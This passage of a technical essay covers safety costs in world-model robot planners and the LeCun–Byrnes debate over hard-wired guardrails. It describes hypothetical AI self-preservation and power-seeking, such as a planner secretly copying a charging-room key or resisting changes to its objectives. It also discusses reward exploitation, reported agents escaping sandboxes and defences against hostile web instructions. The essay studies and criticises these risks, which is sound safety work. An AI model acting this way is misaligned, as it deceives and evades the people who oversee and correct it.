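Freezing the encoder, as DINO-WM does, keeps the inputs stable, but the robot then can't learn distinctions that the encoder misses. A less drastic option is to let the world model change only between versions, slowly enough for engineers to retrain and check the cost terms. "Immutable" would then mean that the cost changes rarely and under supervision. How slowly the model should change depends on who has to keep up. Engineers might retrain a classifier in days, but if the public also has to understand the system, the model's main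 concepts might have to stay nearly the same for years, which is much longer than developers take to release new models.

Another option is to translate latent states into words or physical quantities and define the cost on those. The rule then keeps its meaning, but the translator needs retraining and testing after every update to the world model.

### Translating a goal into a new model

This problem can also arise without neural networks. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers any agent whose goal refers to its own model of the world, which he calls its ontology. If the agent replaces its ontology with a better one, the goal may no longer have a clear meaning, which he calls an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics,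 its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects.

Defining the goal on raw sensor readings avoids the crisis, because the readings don't change with the model. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because readings are only a proxy for what people care about, and the agent may manipulate them. The simulated vehicle that stayed on a hot plate, where its camera couldn't see the damage, shows how such a proxy can fail. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) instead defines the goal on the learned model of the environment, so that the agent doesn't delude itself by altering its observations. The designer writes a specification that will match certain objects in that model. The rule depends on this match, which a later update to the model could break.

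De Blanc proposes translating the goal automatically. He considers models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ gives the probabilities of moving between states, and a matrix $A$ gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. He looks for a matrix $\phi$ that maps each new state to a probability distribution over old states. If $U$ is the old utility function, the new one is $U \circ \phi$, which gives each new state the expected old utility under that distribution.

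A good translation should let each model predict what the other predicts. The method therefore also looks for a matrix $\psi$ that translates in the opposite direction, and chooses both matrices to minimise

$$\sum_x D\big(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi\big) + D\big(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi\big) + \sum_x D\big(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi\big) + D\big(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\psi\big),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, added up over the columns. The first term, for example, translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there, translates the result back and compares it with the new model's own prediction. The paper prints an extra translation matrix in each of the two sensor terms, but the matrix sizes don't fit and the text describes the version given here.

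De Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent's goal is to stand at the right end. Its original model has four squares, and its new model has five. It can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. In the best of ten runs, the search matched the two ends correctly and split the middle square of the five-square corridor almost equally between the two middle squares of the old one. The translated goal is still to stand at the right end.

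A safety rule would be harder to translate. Suppose the old third square had been forbidden, with a safety cost of 1. The same translation gives the new fourth square a cost of 1 and the new third square a cost of about 0.5. With a hard constraint, someone would have to decide whether a cost of 0.5 makes a square forbidden, because matching the structure of two models can't show what the person who wrote the rule would have wanted.

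De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large ontologies. He also leaves continuous models and changes of sensor for later work, so the method can't be applied directly to a latent state with thousands of continuous numbers. Engineers who update an encoder can build a translation more directly by running the old and new encoders on the same images and training a network to convert new states into old ones. The old classifier could then work on the converted states, but it would still miss anything the old encoder failed to capture, and it might fail on predicted states, which can differ from encoded images.

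### Correcting the safety value during use

Engineers can test a new encoder before release, but a floor can get wet while the robot is running. *When World Models Lie* describes a filter that adjusts to such changes during use. It compares each new camera image with what the world model predicted:

1. The encoder converts the image into a latent state $z_t$, and the filter calculates the error $e_t = \|z_t - \hat z_t\|$.
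2. The filter uses past errors to choose a radius $q$ that should cover most future errors.
3. When the task policy proposes an action, the world model predicts the next state, and the filter searches within distance $q$ of it for the state with the lowest safety value.
4. If that value is at or below a threshold, the fallback policy takes over.

The corrected safety value is therefore

$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1}) = \min_{\|z - \hat z_{t+1}\| \le q} V(z).$$

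Suppose the predicted state has a value of 0.3, the threshold is 0.15, and the value falls by 0.2 for each unit of latent distance in the worst direction. With a radius of 0.5, the corrected value is 0.2 and the action goes ahead. If larger errors raise the radius to 2, the corrected value is −0.1 and the filter intervenes.

The radius comes from adaptive conformal inference, a version of conformal prediction that adjusts after every step. If $\alpha$ is the target rate of misses, meaning errors larger than the radius, the filter keeps a working rate $\alpha_t$ and updates it with

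$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \eta\,(\alpha - m_t),$$

where $m_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. The experiments used $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\eta = 0.05$. Each miss lowers the working rate by 0.04, which tends to increase the radius, and each step without a miss raises it by 0.01. One miss therefore balances four steps without one, which keeps the long-run miss rate near 20% even when conditions change.

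The filter also limits the radius, because a very large one would include latent states that don't correspond to anything real. The filter starts with the radius at this limit and becomes less cautious only as evidence accumulates.

The car had crashed on a simulated slippery patch where the predictors made similar predictions. With the new filter, the measured error rose as soon as the car entered the patch, and the filter steered the car away in time. The car also crashed with ACoFi, another adaptive filter. ACoFi adjusts its threshold when the value function differs from its training target, but both came from the same wrong model, so its warning signal stayed at zero for several steps.

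The team changed the length of the model's time steps or gave it old camera images while a simulated arm carried a globe past a vase. Under these changes, the new filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than ACoFi or a filter with no adaptation. More runs ended with the task unfinished but no failure, partly because the task policy had not been trained to resume after an intervention.

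The task for a real robot arm was to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The team replayed 20 failed and 20 successful recordings under each of three conditions with four filters, for a total of 480 runs. When the arm jerked the tomato out, the new filter prevented many of the failures, while ACoFi and the filter with no adaptation prevented few. When the images were ten steps old, about two thirds of a second, the new filter rescued twice as many failed throws as the best of the others. Each step took about 40 milliseconds with the correction and 18 without it, which was fast enough for a robot that acts 15 times a second. But replays can't show whether a policy would finish the task after a rescue.

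The proof gives much weaker assurance than these tests. It bounds the share of steps on which the error exceeds the radius. With the settings for the real arm, the bound after $T$ steps is $0.45 + 17/T$, with a probability of at least 75%. For a ten-second run of 150 steps, the bound allows the error to exceed the radius on about 56% of steps. The proof also assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs, which is doubtful after the kind of change the filter is meant to handle. The paper acknowledges that the filter's own interventions can break this assumption, and that the method reacts to errors and provides no formal safety guarantee.

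The method also corrects for only one of the four kinds of change. It keeps the encoder and the failure classifier fixed and checks for errors in predicted motion. If the encoder doesn't represent laptops, the predicted and observed states can match perfectly while the cup passes over one. If the classifier doesn't recognise a new kind of spill, the value function trained using it won't either, however large the radius.

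### Adapting to a new task or setting

Instead of adding caution, engineers can retrain the system on data from the new setting. *AdaWM* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) did this with a simulated car that had learned to turn right in moderate traffic, using a policy trained in a world model. Either the model or the policy may be out of date in a new task, so AdaWM estimates the mismatch in each at every step and updates the one whose mismatch matters more.

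The table shows the success rate (the share of runs in which the car reached its goal without a collision), followed by a time-to-collision score, where higher is safer.

| New task | No fine-tuning | Policy only | Model only | Alternating | AdaWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout, moderate traffic | 40% / 0.95 | 72% / 0.46 | 60% / 0.95 | 52% / 0.72 | 82% / 2.05 |
| Right turn, dense traffic | 32% / 0.42 | 63% / 1.21 | 48% / 0.83 | 50% / 0.92 | 66% / 1.25 |
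| Left turn, moderate traffic | 28% / 0.25 | 61% / 0.21 | 68% / 1.39 | 60% / 1.09 | 72% / 1.32 |
| Left turn, dense traffic | 35% / 0.15 | 61% / 0.62 | 63% / 1.49 | 58% / 1.21 | 70% / 1.92 |

AdaWM had the highest success rate in every task. At the roundabout, updating only the policy (the "policy only" column) raised success from 40% to 72% but halved the time-to-collision score. Adaptation can therefore improve task success while reducing a safety margin, even when success requires avoiding collisions.

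Wang, Ye and colleagues also found that updating only the model often made the policy's mismatch worse, and that updating only the policy made the model's mismatch worse. A safety rule could become mismatched in the same way. AdaWM's reward includes safety as one weighted term, based on time to collision, alongside terms for comfort, travel time, speed, heading and following the route. The experiments don't test whether the same weights produce the same trade-off after an update. Even with AdaWM, between 18% and 34% of runs did not succeed.

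*FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2024) treats safety as a separate constraint. The method first trains a cautious policy on recorded data. In the new setting, it freezes this policy and trains a second one alongside it. At each step both policies propose an action, and the system picks one at random, with a higher probability for the one that better balances estimated reward and safety cost.

The fine-tuning was tested on a real robot arm that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. In three tasks with unfamiliar obstacles and targets, the arm broke the safety constraint in 50–60% of trials before fine-tuning, 40–45% during it and 20–30% afterwards. The success rate rose from 20–40% to 50–65%. This is a clear improvement after only 40 training updates, but each figure comes from 20 trials, and the arm still hit obstacles in at least a fifth of trials after fine-tuning.

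Safety can also get worse partway through an update. In one of five simulated tasks, the average safety cost rose from 1.5 to 3.4 after 20,000 steps of fine-tuning, then fell to 0.2 after 500,000. Testing only the starting and finished versions would have missed the rise.

The method failed under larger visual changes. Cao and colleagues moved a simulated robot to an environment where the task was the same but the hazards and goals looked entirely different, and it recognised neither. They expect their real robot arm would also fail if the colours of obstacles and goals were swapped, because it would probably mistake an obstacle for the goal.

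Their experiments also suggest a problem with the data engineers use for updates. When all the training data came from a safe policy, the world model learned that every state had a safety cost of zero, and the robot did not take dangerous areas into account. A robot that follows its safety rules produces mostly this kind of data, so retraining on its recent logs could weaken the safety cost unless engineers also include some recordings of violations.

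Wang and colleagues point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that safety filters can also distort the logs. Suppose a policy proposes yanking a bag of sweets, and the filter replaces this with a gentle movement. If the log pairs the proposed yank with the harmless result, a world model trained on it may learn that yanking is safe. The log should record the action the robot carried out and note that the filter intervened.

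### Re-certifying an updated system

The survey describes how to check an updated world-model system before relying on its earlier safety claims. Its main point is that engineers must re-certify the encoder, dynamics model, cost, planner, monitor thresholds and controller together, because changing one part can invalidate assumptions in another. Besides the effects of new encoders and dynamics described above, the survey notes that a changed cost can reverse the ranking of plans, and that new sensors or software can invalidate assumptions about how quickly the system responds.

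The recommendations amount to a release procedure:

1. Keep new training data separate until someone has checked its source, timing and recorded actions.
2. Fix the exact combination of components to be tested, and set the pass marks before looking at the results.
3. Run the old and new versions on the same frozen scenarios, both ordinary and difficult, and add any newly discovered hazards.
4. Recheck predictions, calibration and the ranking of plans, and replace any threshold or margin that no longer holds.
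5. Run the new version in the background without letting it act, or give it limited control, while recording prediction errors, interventions and recoveries.
6. If the results get worse, stop the learning, narrow the conditions of use, ask for human review or return to the previous version.

For the third and fourth steps, the survey offers a simple test of whether an update has changed a decision that matters for safety. For a starting state $z$ and a set of candidate plans $\mathcal{A}$, let $G(M, z, \mathcal{A})$ list the safety-relevant results under model $M$, such as which plans are allowed and which ranks first. The test is

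$$\text{DCE}(M,M') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } G(M,z,\mathcal{A}) \ne G(M',z,\mathcal{A}),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where DCE stands for decision-critical error. In the cup example, the old version ranks Route B first and the new one ranks Route A first, so the test gives 1, even if the new model predicts more accurately. After a change of encoder, the two versions would have to start from the same camera image, since their latent states aren't comparable. A result of 1 isn't always bad, because the update may have corrected an old mistake, so someone still has to check which version is right.

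Rollback also has to restore the whole combination. If engineers restore the old weight of 4 but keep the new encoder, the robot goes over the laptop. If they restore the old encoder but keep a new weight of 40, the robot accepts a detour of up to 40 units instead of 4. Wang and colleagues count a rollback as successful only if the earlier combination is back in place, passes a basic test and is running again before a deadline.

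Frozen scenarios are good at catching known failures that return, but they can't represent a building the robot has never entered. Repeated updates add to the risk. If every release contained a harmful change, and each change had a 5% chance of going undetected, the chance of missing at least one in twelve independent releases would be 46%.

This procedure is a recommendation, and no study in the survey tests it as a whole. The survey draws its evidence from 163 works available up to September 2026 and finds that direct evidence for automatic re-certification of continuously updated world-model systems "remains sparse". The continual-learning studies it reviews measure whether a model forgets old tasks, mostly through task performance, which doesn't show whether the model still behaves safely. Most operational studies test a single detector, controller switch or release, and the survey calls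 testing across versions the largest gap at the operational level. It treats AdaWM and FOSP as evidence that engineers can adapt these systems in a structured way, but not that updated versions keep the old ones' safety properties.

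## The dispute over hard-wired guardrails

Engineers may have to recheck a safety cost after every update, yet LeCun expects guardrail costs to keep AI systems safe even once they surpass human intelligence. Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on how to give such systems good motives, replies that nobody knows how to write such a cost. Much of the disagreement depends on the kind of machine, because a robot arm that plans a few seconds ahead raises different problems from an agent that can do scientific research, even if both choose plans by minimising a cost.

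### LeCun's case

In slides for a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), LeCun argues that AI systems should be controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". His planner minimises a task cost together with guardrail costs, which he defines as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". The task cost applies to the last predicted state, while the guardrail costs apply to every predicted state, so a guardrail could penalise a plan that moves a cup over a laptop halfway through. For long tasks, such as travelling from an office in New York to Paris, a high-level planner sets subgoals for lower-level ones, with guardrails at each level.

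In an earlier version of the talk, given at MIT in 2023, he concluded that guardrails "can make them safe". In 2024 he strengthened this to "safe by construction".

LeCun contrasts this design with language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) after another. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, he argues, then

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

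for an answer of $n$ tokens. With $e = 0.001$, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be correct 37% of the time and one of 5,000 tokens less than 1% of the time.

This argument is weak because it assumes that errors are independent and that a model can never correct one. According to *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, LeCun himself noted in October 2026 that AI can already prove mathematical theorems, which often takes a long chain of correct steps. The formula would also count against a planner, because a robot that makes $n$ decisions, each with an independent probability $e$ of a serious mistake, has the same chance of avoiding a serious mistake in all of them. The two designs have also become more similar. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, LeCun says that language models that generate many answers and pick the best use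 a very primitive form of search.

His argument about jailbreaks is better. At the same October event in Seoul, according to 金融界, he said that certain prompts can get a language model past its safety limits and that fine-tuning alone can hardly constrain it completely. He expects future objective-driven systems to evaluate safety constraints before they act. In a language model, the user's request and the safety training act through the same network, so a cleverly worded request can weaken the training's effect. In a planner with a fixed guardrail, the request should change only the task cost. Today's robots can have this advantage, and far more capable agents would have it too if requests couldn't influence the encoder or the guardrail's weight.

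Tests of language-model agents give some indication of how much checking predicted consequences before acting helps. On a benchmark in which web pages contain hostile instructions, *SafePred* raised compliance with the safety policy from 54.8% to 97.6%. In a test of long-term risks, it raised compliance from 93.2% to 100% and task success from 22.7% to 35.0%. A generic defence also reached 100% compliance in that test, but completed only 2.3% of the tasks. Zhao and colleagues found that relying more heavily on predictions did not steadily improve safety. None of these agents searched for the plan with the lowest cost, so the tests cover only part of LeCun's proposal.

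### What minimising a cost guarantees

The MIT slides apply the idea to a chatbot. A planner would represent possible answers as lists of numbers and search for one that minimises a task cost and guardrail costs for qualities such as factuality and toxicity. A language model would then turn that list into text. LeCun writes that minimising the costs "gives guarantees" and removes the need for fine-tuning on human feedback.

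Even the plan with the lowest total cost can violate a guardrail if doing so reduces the task cost by more than the guardrail cost it adds, as happened when the robot carried water over the laptop. Even with a hard constraint, the planner would still need a good search, an accurate world model and a correct measure of harm.

LeCun acknowledges problems with all three. In the conversation with Manyika, he says that most interesting search problems are intractable, so a planner can usually find only an approximate solution. His Harvard slides list "planning with inaccurate world models" and learning cost modules among the unsolved problems. The chatbot has another weakness, because the guardrails would check the planned numbers and not the text that the language model writes from them for the user.

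"Safe by construction" is therefore too strong a claim, for today's robots as well as for more capable agents. Building a guardrail into the planner can ensure that it counts in every planned decision, but not that it measures the right thing. AMI Labs, the company LeCun founded after leaving Meta, describes its systems as "controllable and safe" and able to plan "subject to safety guardrails", but it doesn't explain on its website how it encodes these guardrails.

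### Byrnes's challenge

Byrnes (2023) replied to LeCun's original position paper in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. The intrinsic cost is the fixed part of LeCun's cost module. Byrnes argues that nobody has written one that gives strong reason to believe an agent would be controllable or care about people if it could do difficult intellectual work, such as scientific research, at a human level. His argument covers the training environment and other design choices as well as the cost formula.

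He doesn't claim the problem is impossible. Most people have some innate drive towards kindness, so some mechanism in the brain must produce it. But nobody knows exactly how that mechanism works, and it may need a childhood in a human body and community, which would be hard to reproduce for an AI.

This part of the critique concerns future agents. An engineer who wants a robot arm to keep away from faces doesn't need the arm to care about people. A distance limit and thorough testing may be enough, because the arm has few ways to cause harm and someone can switch it off.

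### Drives that favour seeking power

LeCun suggests intrinsic costs for low battery and physical damage, and a curiosity drive. Byrnes compares the first two to hunger and pain, and argues that all three could work against human control. The reason is instrumental convergence: almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system stays in operation, acquires resources and stops others from changing the goal.

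Suppose an empty battery has a cost of 10, and a robot predicts that its owners will refuse to recharge it one time in twenty. Relying on them has an expected cost of 0.5. If the effort of secretly copying the key to the charging room has a cost of only 0.2, the planner will choose to copy the key. An engineer could add a large penalty for copying keys, but the lowest-cost plan might then be to persuade a cleaner to leave the door open.

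Byrnes argues that removing the three drives wouldn't solve the problem. Curiosity may be essential for learning, and even an agent that only wants to design a better solar cell would benefit from more money and computing power. Treating the agent well wouldn't be enough either, because an agent without intrinsic kindness might cooperate only while cooperation was useful.

Curiosity may also conflict directly with guardrails. In the conversation with Manyika, LeCun describes a form of curiosity in which a system takes an action because it can't predict the outcome well, then uses the result to correct its model. This works well for learning how toys fall, but a safety rule would normally steer a planner away from actions with uncertain outcomes.

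In the Harvard slides, LeCun responds to fears of a takeover by saying that intelligence doesn't correlate with a desire to dominate and that people are projecting human nature onto machines. This doesn't answer Byrnes, whose argument requires no desire to dominate, only a planner that can work out that more control would lower its cost.

Today's robot planners never generate a plan to copy a key, because they look only a few seconds ahead and don't predict whether someone will agree to recharge them. The argument starts to matter when planners look further ahead and model people's decisions. LeCun's own example of planning a trip to Paris would need some of both.

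### A learned measure of kindness

LeCun's paper also proposes social drives, such as finding human pain unpleasant, but describes them only in a few phrases. Byrnes had to guess how they would work, and he allows that LeCun may have something else in mind. In his version, people watch video from the robot's camera and answer five questions on a scale from 1 to 10:

- Is the robot interacting with humans?
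- Are nearby humans experiencing joy?
- Is the robot in the company of humans?
- Is a human praising the robot?
- Is a human in pain?

Engineers average the scores, with a negative weight on pain, and train a network to predict the result. They then freeze the network and put it in the intrinsic cost.

Byrnes imagines an AI that straps people into beds and keeps them on morphine and heroin, so that they deliriously thank it for continuing. The network might give this scene the maximum score for joy, company, interaction and praise, and zero for pain. Byrnes doesn't think a high score proves that the AI would create this scene, but he sees no strong reason to believe it wouldn't do something similar.

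Both the frozen network and the critic will make mistakes, because the network has to score scenes unlike any that people rated and the critic has to score plans unlike any the agent has tried. The agent will tend to find these mistakes as it searches for low-cost plans. In one of Byrnes's examples, an AI discovers that films of happy people lower its cost, then edits them until strange textures lower it even further. In another, an AI capable of inventing new technology considers so many unusual plans that it finds one the critic wrongly rates as excellent.

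This argument applies to both kinds of machine. In the experiments on model exploitation, the planner's mistakes only stopped a simulated agent from getting through a door. A more capable agent could search a much wider range of plans, including ones that affect many people.

One commenter on Byrnes's post objected that LeCun's intrinsic cost receives latent states instead of raw images. Byrnes replied that this might help the frozen network with unfamiliar scenes but wouldn't remove either problem. Another commenter suggested training a simple classifier of human feelings on top of a model already trained on large amounts of video. That would probably make the ratings more accurate and require fewer labels, but a planner's search could still find the remaining errors.

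The obvious remedy is to penalise unfamiliar plans. Byrnes sees some promise in this, but he worries that the simplest versions would stop the agent from learning or inventing anything new. That limit is acceptable for a robot that parks cars, because it doesn't need to invent new ways of parking. It would be a much greater problem for an agent meant to do research.

### Trial and error

In the Harvard slides, LeCun proposes aligning AI by trial and error, with tests in sandboxes, environments that limit what an AI can affect. He also compares writing objectives for AI to making laws, which already govern people and organisations. The Korean reporter 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, writes that LeCun said in Seoul that AI development with proper safety standards would be safer than building jets, and that gradual progress rules out a sudden takeover.

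Trial and error works for today's robots because engineers can test a robot arm on dummies, correct the cost and try again. It becomes less reliable if an agent can predict that its designers will change its objectives and has reasons to prevent it. Legislators also amend laws when people find loopholes, whereas LeCun wanted an intrinsic cost that nobody could modify from outside. Engineers could still change the cost between versions, but they would need to find the loopholes before a capable agent used them.

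The comparison with jets has a similar limit, because a planner's search tends to find the weak points of its cost function, and the flow of air over a wing involves no such search.

Sandboxes have also failed. Forlini (2026) asked LeCun in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* about recent incidents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun called the sandboxes "leaky and horribly designed" and said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He considers such incidents entirely preventable.

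He may be right that better engineering would have contained these agents. But his own approach to alignment relies on sandboxes, and he thinks many leading AI companies don't understand the security needed to build them. His explanation also fits part of Byrnes's critique. If an agent does exactly what people asked and still breaks into another company's systems, its objective left out something they cared about. A guardrail cost could have corrected that omission only if someone had thought to add one and had found a reliable way to detect a break-in.

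Byrnes also worries about the order of research. If the world model, planner and critic all work before anyone works out how to design the intrinsic cost, researchers could publish a method for building powerful AI with no regard for people while having no method for building a kind one. LeCun wants these systems to be open source, with shared guardrails, but anyone with the code can easily delete a guardrail, even one the agent can't change. In the Harvard slides, LeCun's answer to misuse is that the "Good Guys' AI police" will take down hostile systems. This assumes that the police will have the better AI, which the guardrails don't ensure.

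### Inspecting a planner

Someone can accept most of Byrnes's critique and still prefer an explicit planner with a separate cost, because it may be easier to inspect than a policy that maps images directly to actions, which provides no record of plan costs. Suppose the robot carries water over the laptop, and its log lists the cost of each candidate plan. If Route A has a task cost of 2 and a safety cost of 0, the system failed to detect the laptop. If the safety cost is 1 and the penalty weight is 2, the system detected the laptop but the weight was too low. An engineer can tell these faults apart without understanding the latent state, then rerun the search with one term changed.

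Byrnes partly shares this view. In the comments on his post, he argues that it helps to know which part of a system is the world model and which is the critic, even if each is "a big mess of a trillion uninterpretable floating-point numbers". Engineers know what each part does and how training updates it, so they can try interventions that wouldn't make sense in a single network. He also suggests that if they could interpret the trained critic well enough to check directly whether the agent's motives matched their intentions, the intrinsic cost would not have to be perfect.

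A commenter objected that the labels may be misleading, because the actor and critic could each develop their own partial model of the world, and planning could develop inside the world model. Byrnes thinks such hidden planning is unlikely in this type of system and that engineers could deal with it. He thinks the central danger is the ordinary failure, in which every part does its own job and the result is a harmful plan.

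Unreadable latent states are the more immediate obstacle. A log can record that a plan had a safety cost of 0 without showing what the plan would do. Translating the predicted states into pictures or words may omit the hazard. For a robot that parks a car, an inspector may need only the predicted position and heading. An agent that plans a company's finances over a year would be much harder to check, because harm might come from how people respond to hundreds of individually reasonable steps. If engineers also reject plans whose translations look dangerous, the search may favour dangerous plans whose translations look harmless.

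### Narrow rules and broad ones

LeCun uses "guardrail" for very different kinds of rule. His examples in The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* include "Don't run people over" and a rule against swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife. They also include empathy and subservience to humans. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts* reports that he considers these two essential, along with many simple rules.

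The knife rule is fairly easy to turn into a cost. If $v$ is the speed of the arm, $d$ is its distance from the nearest person in metres, and $k$ is 1 when the gripper holds a knife and 0 otherwise, an engineer might write

$$c = v\,(1 + 4k) \quad \text{if } d < 1.5, \qquad c = 0 \quad \text{otherwise}.$$

The numbers are invented, but each quantity has a clear meaning and someone can test the rule with a dummy and a rubber knife, whereas nobody has a comparable formula for empathy.

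| Rule | What the system has to judge | How it could follow the rule and still do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Don't run people over | Where people are and where the vehicle will go | Swerve into a parked ambulance |
| Don't swing an arm near people | Arm speed, distance, object in the gripper | Slowly hand a knife to a toddler |
| Submit to humans | Whose orders count and what they mean | Help a burglar |
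| Find human pain unpleasant | What people feel and why | Leave the room when someone is hurt |

Narrow rules leave gaps, but engineers can often fill them by adding another rule. The difficulty with broad rules is deciding what they mean. A robot that lowers its cost by avoiding the sight of pain might abandon an injured person, and one that minimises pain at every moment would never help a nurse give an injection. The two broad rules can also conflict, for instance when one person orders the robot to hurt another. *AI and World Models* (2026) similarly argues that many of the considerations people need to check in deployment depend on the human social world as well as the physical one.

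According to The Decoder, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, thinks attempts to keep a more intelligent machine submissive won't work, and instead wants AI to care for people as a mother cares for a child. LeCun called this a simplified version of his own proposal. But Hinton's version leaves out submission, so it would depend even more on a correct account of caring, and Byrnes's challenge applies equally to that account.

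LeCun compares guardrails to instincts, and observes that parental instincts also lead people to protect helpless animals of other species, including some they might otherwise eat. A built-in drive can therefore produce kind behaviour in new situations, but it is hard to predict where such a drive will lead, since evolution presumably didn't favour parental care for the benefit of other species.

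A household robot could be reasonably safe with only narrow rules, if its detectors work and people keep adding rules for the hazards they discover. An agent that negotiates contracts or writes software could also have narrow rules, such as a ban on sending passwords by email. But it could do harm in so many other ways that its safety would depend much more on the broad rules, which nobody yet knows how to write as a cost.
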